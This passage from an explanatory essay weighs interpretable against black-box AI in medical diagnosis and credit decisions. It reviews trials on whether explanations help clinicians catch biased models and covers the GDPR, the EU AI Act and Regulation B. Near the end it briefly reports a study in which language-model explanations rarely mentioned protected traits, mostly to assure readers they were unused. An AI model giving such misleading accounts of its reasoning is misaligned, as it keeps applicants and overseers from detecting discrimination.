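The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case in 2019, based on how medicine works. Doctors often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium's effect on mood is still poorly understood. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Doctors also often base their judgements on associations they can't put into words.

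London argues that an interpretable model doesn't fix this, because it shows associations, not causes, and a reader may be tempted to act on those associations. He proposes that regulators approve a system for a specific task, after tests on varied populations and prospective trials, and keep checking it in use. If a complex model detects more disease, insisting on a simpler one leaves some patients undiagnosed.

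Both sides can use one of London's examples, a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needs intensive care would endanger them. London correctly concludes that the model was fine for predicting deaths under standard care and that nobody had validated it for allocating care. Yet a test against past records would have confirmed the model's accuracy without revealing this danger, whereas anyone who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have asked why.

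Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by criticising the explanations. They argue that doctors who see a heat map tend to assume the model found what they would have looked for themselves. The explanation can also be wrong, which adds a second source of error. Ghassemi and her co-authors consider explanation methods useful for debugging and auditing, but think trust in individual decisions should rest on thorough validation across diverse populations. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that doctors may reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know.

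Rudin and her opponents agree that explanations added to a black box are unreliable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that they are approximations that can still help doctors understand a system, make better decisions with it and justify what they did. Experiments can test whether the explanations improve decisions.

### Two classifiers that agree on every test patient

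Suppose two classifiers for tissue images use the irregularity of the cells, m, on a scale from 0 to 10. Classifier A flags cancer if m is above 5. Classifier B also uses the darkness of the stain, k, and flags cancer if

m + 2(k − 3) > 5

B learned to use the stain because, in its training data, the hospital with the darkest slides also had the most cancer patients. All the test patients come from another hospital, where k is always 3, so B gives each patient the same score as A does.

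On these patients, the two classifiers score the same on every measure of performance. If the hospital changes to a darker dye (k = 4), B flags everyone above 3. With a lighter dye (k = 2), B misses the cancers between 5 and 7.

London could answer that the test covered only one stain, and that he asks for varied sites and continued checks. Testing at a second hospital with a darker stain would expose B's flaw. But testing at ten hospitals that buy the same dye would not, and someone has to think of the dye to know which hospitals to include. As long as the stain stays the same, though, B is as good as A, and patients at that hospital lose nothing if their doctors use it.

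If both classifiers are available as formulas, anyone can see that B uses the stain without collecting new slides. Rudin's advice works best in this situation, but it depends on the inputs having names that reveal the stain. Pathologists regard unusually dark nuclei as a sign of cancer, so an interpretable model might well include "dark nuclei" as an input. Doctors would find that sensible, but a darker dye would still raise the value. If the inputs are the 768 coordinates of a representation, the formula reveals nothing about the stain. A heat map might highlight the same nuclei for both classifiers.

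The simplest way to tell A from B is to vary the stain and see whether the score changes. This test works on both black-box and interpretable models. A validation plan could include it, but one that only requires high accuracy on more patients would leave it out.

### Do explanations help people catch a biased model?

Even experts often follow wrong advice from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

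In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect against this. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge the causes of patients' breathing failure from case descriptions and X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant things such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how that changed with AI, in percentage points.

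| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not prevent the biased models from misleading clinicians. The difference of about 2 points between clinicians with and without heat maps could be chance, but the 95 per cent interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, doesn't rule out a modest benefit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss among clinicians with heat maps in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency, but clinicians without them lost more. To catch the bias, a clinician would have had to infer from highlighted bones that the model was using the patient's age.

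Heat maps add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

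In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, the decisions of a loan model that used sex as an input and favoured men. Six groups each saw a different style of explanation. People whose explanation stated each input's effect averaged 39.0 on a test of how well they understood the model, while those who had to infer the effects averaged 23.5. People who understood the model better tended to see more bias in it, and people who saw more bias trusted it less.

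The survey's direct question about discriminating factors may have suggested the idea to respondents. The larger difference from the heat-map trial is that "sex" was a named column. If the loan model had picked up sex from a text's vector, the same charts would have had no bar for it.

More explanation can also lead people to follow a bad model more often. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts everyone will pass. They split 83 people into three groups and gave each group a different amount of accurate but unhelpful information, leaving out anything that would have revealed the model's use of race and sex. The group given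 the most information, including charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates, followed the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. In the group given the least, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody worked out how the model made its predictions.

The evidence for a more hopeful recent result is weak. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 26.6 percentage points alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. But participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the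 chart, and gaps due to chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time regardless of race would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

Some studies do find that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes another in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones based on typical examples. Experience also matters. *When Reasoning looks like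 Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI blindly, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

How helpful an explanation seems is a poor measure of whether it works. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more convincing a language model's explanations were, the worse users became at spotting its wrong answers. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people estimating house prices let the AI decide more often when its explanations gave ranges of values that would change the result. Feature scores and single-value counterfactuals made no significant difference. Letting the AI decide more often improves the estimates only when the AI is right.

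### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

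Rudin objected that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a customer in Austria a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have led to a different result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

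The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The court's suggestion about different data also supports testing the model directly rather than listing attribution scores, which may not show how the output would change.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It lets people affected by certain high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. Most diagnostic software falls outside Article 86 because the Act regulates that software through the rules for medical devices, and Article 86 refers to a separate list of uses.

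The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses on that list. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system. Whether a borrower can already invoke Article 86 therefore depends on whether legislators adopted the proposal and how they worded it.

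In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders that refuse credit to give the principal reasons, at least on request. The reasons must be specific, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor matters.

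The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons when they deny credit. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders should check any older circular against that list before citing it. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not the circulars.

### A loan model that reads bank statements

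Suppose a US lender passes the descriptions of an applicant's bank transactions through a text extractor. A linear head computes a total score by adding points from the resulting vector, the applicant's income and their missed payments. The lender refuses an applicant with 45 points.

The commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or below the average of all applicants.

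| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| Transaction text | 15 | 35 | 28 |

Compared with people who barely qualified, the applicant lost the most points on the text (20), followed by missed payments (12) and income (5). Compared with all applicants, missed payments come first (14), then the text (13) and income (12). The main reason depends on the baseline, and either answer is acceptable. The text ranks first or second in both comparisons, so the lender can hardly leave it out of the stated reasons.

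"Your transaction descriptions" is a poor reason, though, because it doesn't tell the applicant what was wrong with them. To find out, the lender can edit the statement and run the model again. If removing three payments to payday lenders raises the text's contribution from 15 points to 33, the lender can defend "recent payday loans" as a reason. If changing the names of a few Polish grocery shops has the same effect, the lender has found possible discrimination by national origin. If no edit that anyone can describe makes much difference, the lender can't give the specific reason that Regulation B requires, however accurate the model is.

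Asking a language model to write the letter would not solve this. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that explanations written by language models mentioned protected characteristics, such as sex and age, only 1.1 to 6.8 per cent of the time. Excluding one dataset, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the model had not used them. Withholding those characteristics from one language model made it invent more values for women and young employees.

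The lender could instead use the text only to extract named facts, such as the number of payday loans in the past year and the number of months in which the applicant paid the rent on time. Whole numbers like these leave little room for leakage. The applicant can check them against the bank statement, and the lender can calculate exactly how many fewer payday loans would have been enough. If the simpler model is less accurate, the difference is the accuracy that the text vector was adding, and Rudin's weaker rule would require the lender to report it.
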